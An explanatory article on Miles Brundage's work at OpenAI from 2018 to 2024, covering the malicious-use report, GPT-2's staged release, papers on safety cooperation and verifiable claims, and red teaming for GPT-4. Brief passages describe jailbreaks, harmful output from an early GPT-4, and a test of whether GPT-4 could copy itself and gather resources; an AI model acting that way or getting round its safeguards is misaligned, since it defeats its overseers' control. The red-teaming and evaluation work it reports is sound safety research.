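# Miles Brundage at OpenAI: why he joined in 2018, what he worked on and why he left

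## Why he left Oxford for OpenAI in 2018

Miles Brundage works on AI policy, or how governments, companies and other institutions should handle artificial intelligence. From 2018 to 2024 he worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, where he tried to make AI safer, mostly by means other than engineering. He helped shape how the company released its systems, led a policy research team, and eventually told executives and the board where he thought the company was unprepared. He now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of the most advanced AI, according to the Center for New American Security's *Dr. Miles Brundage*.

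Brundage worked in energy before he moved into AI. After a politics degree in Washington, he spent two years at ARPA-E, a US government agency for advanced energy research, according to his website. He was a special assistant there and wanted to do more research and less administration, he said in Weights & Biases' *Miles Brundage*, a 2020 podcast interview. So he began a doctorate at Arizona State University on the social side of science and technology. At first he studied solar power and biofuels and took a few AI classes on the side. His interest in AI began in about 2012, according to ASU News' *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence, responsible innovation through collaboration* (2017).

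In 2016, before finishing his doctorate, he became a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which researched humanity's long-run prospects. The institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) lists four areas of work: macrostrategy (working out which considerations matter most for humanity's future), technical AI safety, AI strategy and biological risk. Brundage worked on AI strategy, which dealt with how geopolitics and governance affect advanced AI. He ran workshops that brought academics together with people from nonprofits and companies such as Google, and in September 2017 he spoke to a parliamentary group on AI in London, the institute reported.

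### The malicious use report

His best-known work from Oxford began with one of those workshops. On 19 and 20 February 2017 he and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chaired a meeting called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism spent the first day on possible attacks and defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) presented the results a year later. Its 26 authors came from more than a dozen institutions, including the two research centres, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Center for a New American Security. Three authors, Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI.

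"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" defined malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. It excluded accidents, as well as races in which developers who mean no harm skimp on safety to get ahead of each other, a subject Brundage worked on a good deal elsewhere.

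Their central argument is that AI could largely remove the choice attackers usually have to make between reach and precision. Ordinary phishing, the mass mailing of fraudulent messages, costs little but rarely works. Spear phishing works much better, but it takes skilled labour, because the attacker studies one victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. If software can do the research and the writing, attackers can tailor messages to many victims at once. Since a trained system costs little to copy, more people can attack, they can do it more often, and they can target victims who were previously not worth the effort. AI doesn't have to outperform people for this to happen. At the launch, Brundage warned of systems that were less capable than humans but "nevertheless much more scalable than human labour", in a statement that the University of Cambridge published.

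The authors worked through three domains:

- **Digital security.** Spear phishing is the standard example.
- **Physical security.** In one invented scenario a cleaning robot slips into a finance ministry among the ministry's own machines of the same brand. It sweeps corridors until it recognises the minister, then approaches and explodes.
- **Political security.** Here the worry was surveillance, propaganda and faked video.

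The last of these began to happen while they were still writing. Late in 2017, people started posting pornographic "deepfakes" with other people's faces swapped in, and the authors added a passage about it, Brundage said in Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018). In his dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he conceded that the experts had foreseen fake media in general but not this use.

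The four recommendations were broad. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should treat AI as dual-use, meaning that the same work can serve good and harmful ends, and let that influence what they study and whom they warn. The field should adopt practices from areas with more experience of dual-use risks, such as computer security. The workshop participants especially favored red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Finally, a wider range of people, from civil society to national security, should join the discussion.

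The ideas about publishing were more concrete and closer to what Brundage would soon be doing. Machine learning researchers shared most of their work, often including the source code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether some findings should be published late or not at all. They suggested studying risk assessments before publication, in which someone would judge how much openness was appropriate for work in sensitive areas such as digital security. Biologists and computer security researchers already did this. Another option was central access, where customers use a system through its provider without seeing the technical details. A third was to share certain results only with organisations that met standards of security and ethics.

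The authors posed all of this as questions. They acknowledged that risk assessments might be premature and stressed how much research gains from openness. They also saw that a company could cite the risk of misuse when its real motive was to keep something from competitors, and they asked anyone who held work back to give reasons in public. They did not expect secrecy to stop a determined and well-funded attacker, who could steal the code.

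The report had little direct effect, according to Brundage, its lead author. He wrote in 2019 that some scholarly discussion had followed but that publication norms had apparently not changed. They began to shift faster that year, after OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. Brundage had worked on that decision, so he is hardly a neutral judge of its importance. If he is right, it did more to change publication norms than a widely discussed report by 26 authors.

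### OpenAI in 2018

When Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018, it was a nonprofit research company; it set up a for-profit arm in 2019. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, defined AGI as AI capable of most or even all human tasks, which is roughly how people in the field use the term. Brundage came to consider the term "overloaded" because it suggests a single threshold, whereas he expected capability to rise gradually.

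In April 2018 OpenAI adopted a Charter, a short statement of principles. It was publishing most of its research at the time, but wrote in the Charter that it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. Two months earlier, Brundage and his co-authors had asked whether the whole field might need to do the same. So he was joining an organisation that had already accepted, in outline, that some AI research might be too risky to publish.

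The exact date of his move is uncertain because his own accounts give only the year. Y Combinator still introduced him as an Oxford fellow on 25 April 2018. By 6 November, Smith (2018), host of the podcast *Eye on A.I.*, described him as a member of OpenAI's policy team, though the episode was recorded while Brundage was still at Oxford.

### The case for working inside a company

No statement of his reasons from 2018 has come to light. The available sources are career advice from June 2017 (about a year before the move), the 2020 interview, and the October 2024 post announcing his departure. Together they form a fairly coherent argument, but Brundage did not set it out as a whole, and he stated parts of it only years later.

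Much of the reason for the move was that AI developers make many of the decisions about how AI is used. Where no law covers a new technology, the people who build it choose who may use it, what safeguards it has and how much to disclose. Others copy those choices or come to expect them, so in practice they become policy. Brundage and colleagues expressed a mild version of this idea in the report of February 2018, writing that AI researchers and their employers were in "a unique position to shape the security landscape". In 2020 he told Weights & Biases that developers should deal with misuse in the design phase and not wait for the harm, which only developers can do. He gave the strong version in October 2024, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, where he wrote that much of the decision-making about the most advanced AI was up to people at the companies and not determined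 by regulation, and that every product release influenced norms and how AI is regulated. By then he had watched this for six years, so the essay doesn't show that he held the view as strongly in 2018.

He also thought research could make a real difference in AI policy because the field was short of answers. He told Weights & Biases in 2020 that people in energy and climate had a decent idea of what to do and mainly lacked the political will, whereas in AI it was "not even clear what we want". He had expressed a similar view before the move, telling Wiblin in 2017 that the field had reached the stage of high-level principles but had nothing "super actionable". This explains why he switched from energy to AI, but not why he left a university for a company, since he was already looking for answers at Oxford.

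The best evidence for that step is the advice he gave in 2017, when Wiblin asked what someone interested in policy could do at OpenAI or at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Brundage replied that they could do to some extent what an academic does, which is to think about what the problems are and try to develop solutions. The benefit was "more direct exposure" to AI development, which helps in seeing what problems arise from existing systems rather than imagined future ones. He added that both organisations seemed to be playing a positive role, since their researchers had drawn attention to AI safety early on. This is the clearest reason for working at a company that he gave before he joined one. It is a researcher's reason, concerned with a better view of the technology and some "thought leadership", and hardly at all with power over what a company releases.

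The better view mattered for the kind of work he did. He told Y Combinator that at Oxford he looked for coming misuse partly by reading new papers and asking which techniques would soon be cheap and easy enough for wide use. But papers leave things out, and Brundage noted in his dissertation that engineering know-how was unevenly spread and only sometimes published. He also noted that Google Brain and DeepMind routinely ran experiments on hundreds or thousands of computing cores, while researchers elsewhere used fewer than a hundred. In 2020 he said that such opportunities were part of what drew academics into industry. He was speaking generally, not about himself, and he wasn't sure it was a good thing. He and his colleagues had just called for more generous computing resources for academics, to redress the balance.

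Brundage was also enthusiastic about OpenAI. In the 2024 post he recalled staying up all night writing down his thoughts when it was announced in December 2015, and said he had decided some years before that to devote his life to something close to its mission. The dates fit what he told ASU News in early 2017, well before he joined OpenAI, so he was probably not just remembering it fondly in a farewell to colleagues.

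Another of his concerns fits the move well, although he never gave it as a reason. In 2017 he told Wiblin that technical work on safety was advancing, but few people had asked how to make developers use it. A company or country afraid of losing its lead has an incentive to skimp on safety. He sketched a possible bargain in which developers would get access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring and followed certain practices. He thought some coordination was possible because so few organisations had the necessary talent and computers. He was more cautious about governments. He wanted them to hire people who understood AI, but feared they might worsen an arms race if they took charge. If a handful of laboratories have to reach an agreement, it makes sense to work towards it from inside one of them.

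The weak point is that the same pressures would affect his own employer. A company tempted to skimp on safety may also be tempted to ignore its policy staff, and anyone who studies AI policy while on its payroll has a conflict of interest. His 2017 answer about OpenAI and DeepMind mentioned neither problem. By 2020 he did see that the openness he relied on might not last. He told Weights & Biases that AI companies published so much partly because researchers wanted to publish and were scarce enough to influence company policy. That could change if a company suddenly saw "a huge commercial potential" in its work and became less open.

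## How the staged release of GPT-2 worked

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, and said it would not publish the full version. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Brundage and six others wrote the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. Its predecessor was less than a tenth of the size. GPT-2 could stay coherent for a page or more, but it was erratic. About half its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

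OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. Its staff had found that, after some further training on Amazon reviews, the model could write new ones to match a chosen star rating. Brundage later told Weights & Biases that the fake reviews and fake news stories had seemed "pretty scary". In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview from the day of the announcement, he also said the model could write at "a superhuman rate and scale". The malicious use report, which he co-wrote, had raised the same worry about phishing.

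OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2, with code for generating text and a technical paper. It kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. Some news outlets got to try a demonstration, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly in six months. It knew that some other laboratories could build the same model, but hoped that fewer of them would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss the consequences.

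### An attempt to start a norm

Developers had withheld models and code before. Brundage told 80,000 Hours that this case was different because OpenAI had explicitly based its decision on the risk of misuse and had explained this in public to encourage debate. The aim was to establish "an explicit norm at AI Labs". His colleague Amanda Askell stressed honesty, saying that even people who disagreed could see roughly how OpenAI had reached its decision.

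Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared the announcement to a manufacturer opening its publicity for a lawn mower by saying that it sometimes drips oil on the grass. He said reporters thought such flaws got too little coverage, so OpenAI was giving them one to write about. Critics later complained about hype, and OpenAI did want press attention for the risk.

### Four releases in nine months

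The February announcement gave no timetable for publishing larger versions of the model. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, in an update that lists Brundage as first author. The plan was to publish progressively larger versions, with time between releases for people to study each one and discuss its effects. OpenAI would also share the larger versions privately with partners in AI and security.

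The table shows the four versions. The last column gives the average credibility score, out of 10, that readers gave each version's writing in a Cornell University survey, which OpenAI reported in November.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
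| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In May the company had little hard evidence, but it judged that the second version carried more risk than the first and much less than the full model, and that many others could already train something similar. It also considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human help this took, what signs of use it could find and how much demand there was for good uses, though it admitted it was still unsure about some of these. To help outsiders study detection, it published sample texts from all four sizes, about 250,000 for each model and setting, so researchers could examine the withheld models' output without having the models.

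By August, OpenAI could report results from the Cornell research. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects a person working with the model rather than the model alone. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious in general about releasing language models.

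Detection looked difficult too. The available detectors had accuracies in the low to mid-90s percent, and OpenAI thought a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose, for example, that 1% of a million posts are machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flag 49,500 genuine posts, so about five in six of the posts it flagged would be genuine.

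OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version anyway. It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the model was becoming less useful, though nobody had yet published a full-size version. The software company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged approaches, which is the best early evidence that other developers were taking up the norm Brundage wanted.

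Four research groups were meanwhile studying both the new version and the unreleased one:

- Cornell studied how susceptible people were to machine-written disinformation.
- The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism looked at how extremists might use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon examined its biases.
- The University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked after someone had trained the model further on a particular kind of text.

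OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless misuse of the August version or a partner's findings changed its mind.

OpenAI had chosen these partners and controlled their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey, noted that outside testers in such arrangements may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results, so it recommended that a neutral third party decide who gets access. The GPT-2 partners do not seem to have held back much, though. The Middlebury researchers showed that further training could make the model produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists or anarchists.

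### The decision to release the largest version

OpenAI published the full model in November. Brundage explained the reasoning to Weights & Biases the following year. At the start, he said, nobody at OpenAI knew how much more convincing the text would become as the model grew, though they had a rough sense that larger models needed fewer attempts to produce a good result. They eventually found that the two largest versions differed little. If the gap had been wider, releasing the full model would have seemed riskier.

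Survey readers rated the 774-million version 0.65 points more credible than the 355-million one, and the full model only another 0.19 points higher. But Brundage said the full model did significantly better on standard language tests, which made it more useful for research, and that releasing it would let other scientists reproduce OpenAI's results. Other developers were also releasing models by then. Another reason OpenAI gave for the release was that detectors became more accurate when trained on the output of larger models.

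The comparison is sensible but based on limited evidence. The Cornell researchers surveyed people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, on separate dates for the three models. The first round had 125 readers for each text and used a single New York Times story about North Korea, according to the methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). A gap of 0.19 points in such surveys may be due to chance. That supports OpenAI's view that the models were close, but only for this sort of news.

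Readers' credibility scores for finished articles also measured only part of the danger. A model that needs fewer attempts to produce a usable message saves a spammer work, even if the finished text is no more convincing.

Deciding whether to release a model by comparing it with the previous version has a more general weakness. The comparison can show that the new release adds little risk beyond the last one, but not that the last one was safe. In August OpenAI had released a version whose writing readers found nearly as credible as real journalism, and by November that version had become the baseline. A developer could reach a dangerous model through a series of small steps, each of which looked harmless compared with the one before.

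### Hype, reproducibility and the missing misuse

Nolan reports that many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and that some called the announcement a publicity stunt. Clark's lawn mower shows that publicity was part of the plan. But the company hedged its warning heavily, saying that GPT-2 might be dangerous without claiming to know that it was.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the institutions behind the malicious use report, argued that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model. In 2020 Brundage acknowledged to Weights & Biases that avoiding harm, in case GPT-2 was very dangerous, conflicted somewhat with letting people verify the claim that it was. OpenAI's sample texts and research partnerships partly resolved this conflict, but they came three months after the announcement. Until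 then, journalists had tried a demonstration of the full model, while most researchers had only a version 8% of its size.

Opinion outside OpenAI was divided. The online magazine The Gradient published an open letter asking for the model's release, but also ran *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the decision to withhold it. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the website of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a case for release, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. OpenAI's staff disagreed too, and Brundage said that the company's cautious wording reflected their competing values.

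By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", which gave the critics another argument. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code, instructions or actual cases of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

The lack of observed misuse is decent evidence against widespread abuse of GPT-2 but poor evidence against small-scale abuse. Machine-written text was hard to detect, so OpenAI would probably have missed a few hundred fake reviews. A large campaign would have been more likely to leave other traces, such as groups of linked accounts or attackers exchanging advice. The evidence also covers only the smaller versions, since the public did not yet have the largest.

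No disaster is known to have followed the full release, but that doesn't show that the caution worked. Either the delay prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent. The second explanation is more likely, because the nine months produced no strong defence. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for use on its own. Brundage offered a plausible reason for the lack of harm in 2020, when he said language models might not yet be good enough to replace what people were already doing, for honest or malicious purposes. That explanation gives no reason to expect that better models would also do little harm.

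Brundage told Weights & Biases that it made sense to be a little cautious before a "potentially irreversible decision" if there were ways to learn more first. This defence of the staged release did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. Once people have copies of a model, its developer cannot get them back. Delaying release keeps the model from honest users and researchers, but the developer can end the delay at any time.

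The argument works only if the model stays private in the meantime and the new information could change the decision. Replication weakened the first condition, and in a later case it was not met at all. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI offered access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the model, and the model leaked after 12 days.

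On the second condition, OpenAI said that bad news could alter its plans, but its public posts named no credibility score or level of misuse that would have stopped the release, so outsiders couldn't tell how bad the results would have to be. The only demanding figure it published was the accuracy a working detector would need, but OpenAI didn't make this a condition for release and released the full model without reaching it. By Brundage's account, the survey results did influence the last decision, so the waiting was more than a formality.

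Clark, who had helped write the announcement, later became warier of using imagined future risks to justify present policy. He called this a big problem in a look back at GPT-2 that Willison (2024) summarised. He still supported the original recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

### The dispute of March 2025

The argument resumed in March 2025, several months after Brundage left OpenAI, when the company set out its principles in *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI wrote that it used to picture AGI arriving in a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. On that view, a developer can only practise for the jump by "treating the systems of today with outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said was "the approach we took for GPT‑2".

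OpenAI now expected a series of gradually more useful systems. It argued that if progress is gradual, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It called this approach of releasing systems in steps and learning from how people use them "iterative deployment".

OpenAI probably changed the sentence about GPT-2 soon after publication, and the original may have been harsher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* as describing caution "disproportionate to their apparent power", and Brundage also used the word "disproportionate" in his reply.

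Brundage praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting history. In a post on X that Nolan quotes, he said that no part of the GPT-2 release had rested on expecting AGI to arrive in a jump. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, so the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He conceded that an immediate release would probably have been fine in hindsight, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He argued that nobody knew this in 2019. Mowshowitz agreed that the worries look silly only in retrospect.

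Statements from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI justified the decision by citing fake news, impersonation and spam, and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI in its announcement. On the same day, Brundage told 80,000 Hours that there was growing evidence of "a more sort of gradual world", the view that OpenAI later presented as a correction. His "none of it" may be too strong, because he can't speak for everyone who took part and has described a range of opinions inside the company. OpenAI was right that GPT-2 was partly practice, though one can also practise for gradual change. It had written in February that its concerns might grow and that the field would eventually need norms for publication.

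"100% consistent" is an exaggeration too. In February, OpenAI announced only that it was withholding the model, not that it would release it in stages. Giving people a model to keep also differs in practice from offering access to one that runs on the company's own computers, as ChatGPT does. Mowshowitz argued that a developer can responsibly move much faster when it runs the model itself, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

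How far the lesson from GPT-2 applies depends partly on how much each release differs from the last. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and differ only slightly, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit that pattern. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI took the episode as support for iterative deployment, but the episode supports Brundage's kind of caution equally well, since the company found the failures while few people could use the model.

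Brundage worried most about the burden of proof. He thought the passage meant that concerns were alarmist unless there was "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and that the company should otherwise "just keep shipping". That is a harsh reading of the whole document, in which OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise and that it might limit some future systems to trusted users. But his objection to the GPT-2 example holds. Nobody could have produced overwhelming evidence either way in February 2019, and most of what OpenAI later learned about the model came from the nine months when it held back the full version.

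## Policy research and AGI readiness work inside OpenAI

A developer that holds a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, may lose ground to rivals that don't. Brundage was working on this problem while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, July 2019) examines why AI companies might invest less in safety than they would prefer, and what could change that. All three authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation.

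### Why rivals might skimp on safety

Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products, since customers avoid dangerous ones, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developers may not know either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, such as defendants whom biased software rates as likely to reoffend. And a company may give too little weight to a disaster whose damages it could never pay.

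Competition makes this worse. Testing delays a product's release, which can lose a company money if the first to market gets most of the reward. When one company cuts its testing, the others fall behind unless they do the same. They may all end up with riskier systems and no lead over one another. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

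Here is an example with invented numbers. Companies A and B are building similar systems, and each can either take care or rush. Each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A rushes** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 6 by rushing and 4 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and nothing by taking care. So A rushes whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2, when both could have had 4 by taking care.

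Now suppose that courts start making companies pay for accidents, which cuts the reward for rushing alone from 6 to 3. A's best choice then depends on what it expects B to do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B taking care. Taking care is worth 4p to A on average, while rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so taking care is better if p is above two-thirds. If customers also pay extra for a safer product, so that a company that takes care alone gets 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one-half.

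Askell and colleagues used this kind of comparison to identify five conditions that favour cooperation. Companies are more likely to take care if they trust each other to do so, if they gain a lot when everyone does, and if they lose little by being careful alone. It also helps if they gain little by rushing alone and if they all do badly when everyone rushes.

The paper suggested four ways to bring about these conditions. People could correct mistaken beliefs about AI risks and about how far companies' interests conflict. Companies could do joint research, within the limits of antitrust law, and open more of their work to outside scrutiny. Governments and others could reward high safety standards, for example with early access to new computing hardware. The paper also cited a promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project"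 that came close to building AGI first. Such a promise makes losing the race less damaging for both OpenAI and the rival, but OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified.

The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that this might be false because latecomers can learn from a pioneer and often do better. They described their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. Their model also assumes that companies take either full care or none, and that each can see what the other is doing.

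The paper was also cautious about self-regulation. The US nuclear industry's own inspection body is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's voluntary programme. The paper suggested that this may be because a government regulator backs the nuclear body and can impose penalties.

The paper is theoretical, so it can't show how much AI companies cut corners in practice, and its effect on OpenAI is hard to trace. Brundage still made its argument in his 2024 departure post, writing that people assume others will cut corners and "can't tell what the ground truth is".

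### Claims that outsiders can check

In the example, A has to be two-thirds sure that B is taking care, and B's word may not be enough. Brundage's next big report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), was about how to provide better evidence than that. It had 59 authors from 30 institutions and followed a workshop in April 2019.

More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by then, but outsiders had few ways to find out whether anyone followed them. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" compared this with aviation, where passengers trust the technology, laws and institutions that keep aircraft safe rather than a manufacturer's publicity about safety. It argued that AI developers should likewise make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that are precise enough to be proved wrong and that people can support with evidence. For example, an outsider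 with the right access can check the claim "We follow this written procedure for handling users' data", but "We act in society's interest" is too vague to check.

Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations, in three groups:

- **Institutions.** Study how to organise and fund outside audits, run red-team exercises, pay outsiders who find bias or safety flaws, and share information about AI incidents.
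- **Software.** Set requirements for audit trails (logs of how people built and ran a system), support research into how models work internally, and use techniques that protect private data.
- **Hardware.** Develop security features for AI chips, measure precisely how much computing power a project uses, and fund enough computing power for academics to test companies' claims.

One of the report's examples, a check on computing power, shows how several of these fit together. With invented figures, it might go like this:

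1. A developer claims that it trained only one large model in June and that this took 180,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip running for one day).
2. It gives an auditor its training logs and its data centre records, on condition that the auditor keeps them confidential.
3. The auditor finds that the company has 10,000 chips, which could supply 300,000 chip-days in June. The logs show 180,000 for the model and 40,000 for other work.
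4. That leaves 80,000 chip-days unexplained. The developer has to show that the chips stood idle or say what they were doing, because it could have used them to train something it did not report.
5. The auditor publishes a conclusion without revealing the company's secrets.

This follows a method common in aviation and nuclear safety, in which a developer states a claim, the evidence for it and an explicit argument connecting the two. Adding up computing use was harder in practice, because developers had no standard way to measure it and chips can do the same calculation at different levels of precision, which makes totals difficult to compare. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked only that one or more laboratories try to account in detail for the computing used in a single project. A clean result would show only that the developer had reported its training honestly, not that the model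 was safe.

Brundage was therefore already considering outside auditing, which later became his main work, in 2020. He and his co-authors accepted that developers have good reasons to keep trade secrets, personal data and easily misused systems private, but noted that this secrecy can also help them avoid scrutiny. An independent auditor with privileged access could examine this material without making it public. The auditor might be a private organisation or a public body with the power to impose penalties. They did not settle who should pay and recommended only a task force to study the options. They wanted private audits to complement government regulation, not replace it.

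*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also acknowledges that narrow claims are easier to verify than the broad ones people care about most, such as whether a system is safe. Even when a claim is easy to check, nobody may check it. If it proves false, the people it affects may lack the power to make the company change. The paper concludes that regulation would be necessary too.

Two of Brundage's later papers dealt more directly with government's role. "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) argued that self-regulation was a useful first step for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, but that governments would have to make sure developers met safety standards. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024) argued that hardware is a practical point of control for governments because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable"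 and has a very concentrated supply chain.

### Outside testers and the first system cards

Red teaming is the clearest case of a recommendation from the 2020 report appearing in OpenAI's practice. Brundage wrote in 2024 that his teams had started the company's external red teaming programme and driven its first several system cards, the documents that set out a model's tests, risks and safeguards. This is his own account, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* supports it a little, because it uses the 2020 report's definition of red teaming word for word.

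GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month. More than 50 took part, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. The Financial Times (2023) reported that each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work over several months, and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour.

OpenAI first guessed which areas were most dangerous, then had the experts probe them and repeated the tests as it added safeguards. One version they tested, GPT-4-early, could follow instructions but had few safeguards. People who deliberately probed it could get hate speech, encouragement to self-harm and material useful for planning attacks. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet do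 so.

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI trained it to refuse direct requests for illicit advice and made it less vulnerable to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round its safeguards. OpenAI also trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to help its staff detect misuse. The released model made things up less often than the latest GPT-3.5 model, scoring 19 percentage points higher on one kind of internal test and 29 points higher on another. But those figures don't show how much the red teaming contributed, because they compare GPT-4 with an older model.

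The arrangement had other weaknesses, several of which OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI chose the testers, most of whom had higher degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It wrote that their backgrounds had probably influenced what they looked for. These testers worked with early versions and precursors of the released model. OpenAI tested the release version internally on 10 March 2023, four days before launch. OpenAI described its safeguards as "limited" and "brittle in some cases".

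The model could also be connected to other services after the tests. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the testers, told the Financial Times that the system they had tried was "frozen", and asked what would happen if it had access to the internet. OpenAI was then introducing plug-ins, which connect a model to outside services, and said it had tested them before launch.

The programme had grown by the time OpenAI tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could hold spoken conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the company used more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. This partly corrected the narrow selection of testers for GPT-4. Developers have since automated some of the work. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes red teaming by self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing against each other. The 2020 report had suggested using AI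 to test AI, partly because complex systems might need more tests than people could run.

OpenAI kept publishing system cards after Brundage left, but David Robinson, one of the people responsible for them, came to doubt that the company was careful enough. Robinson led transparency work on its safety team. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He blamed a culture of rushing from one launch to the next more than any missing rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that Robinson wanted AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants.

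Robinson also criticised iterative deployment as trial and error, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures were growing in scale as systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures. 爱范儿 reported that some readers were unimpressed and said people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold.

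This is one insider's view, but Robinson knew the reports better than almost anyone and had good reason to think well of them. The public can learn from a system card what a company tested and found, but publishing one doesn't give staff more time for testing or make anyone postpone a launch. Robinson's objection to trial and error also applies to Brundage's defence of the GPT-2 release, since learning from mistakes is a good method only while the mistakes are small enough to recover from.

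### Advice to executives and the board

Brundage joined OpenAI as a research scientist, then became head of policy research and finally Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. In the last role he had an AGI Readiness team and advised executives and the board. He came to distinguish OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI and its competitors.

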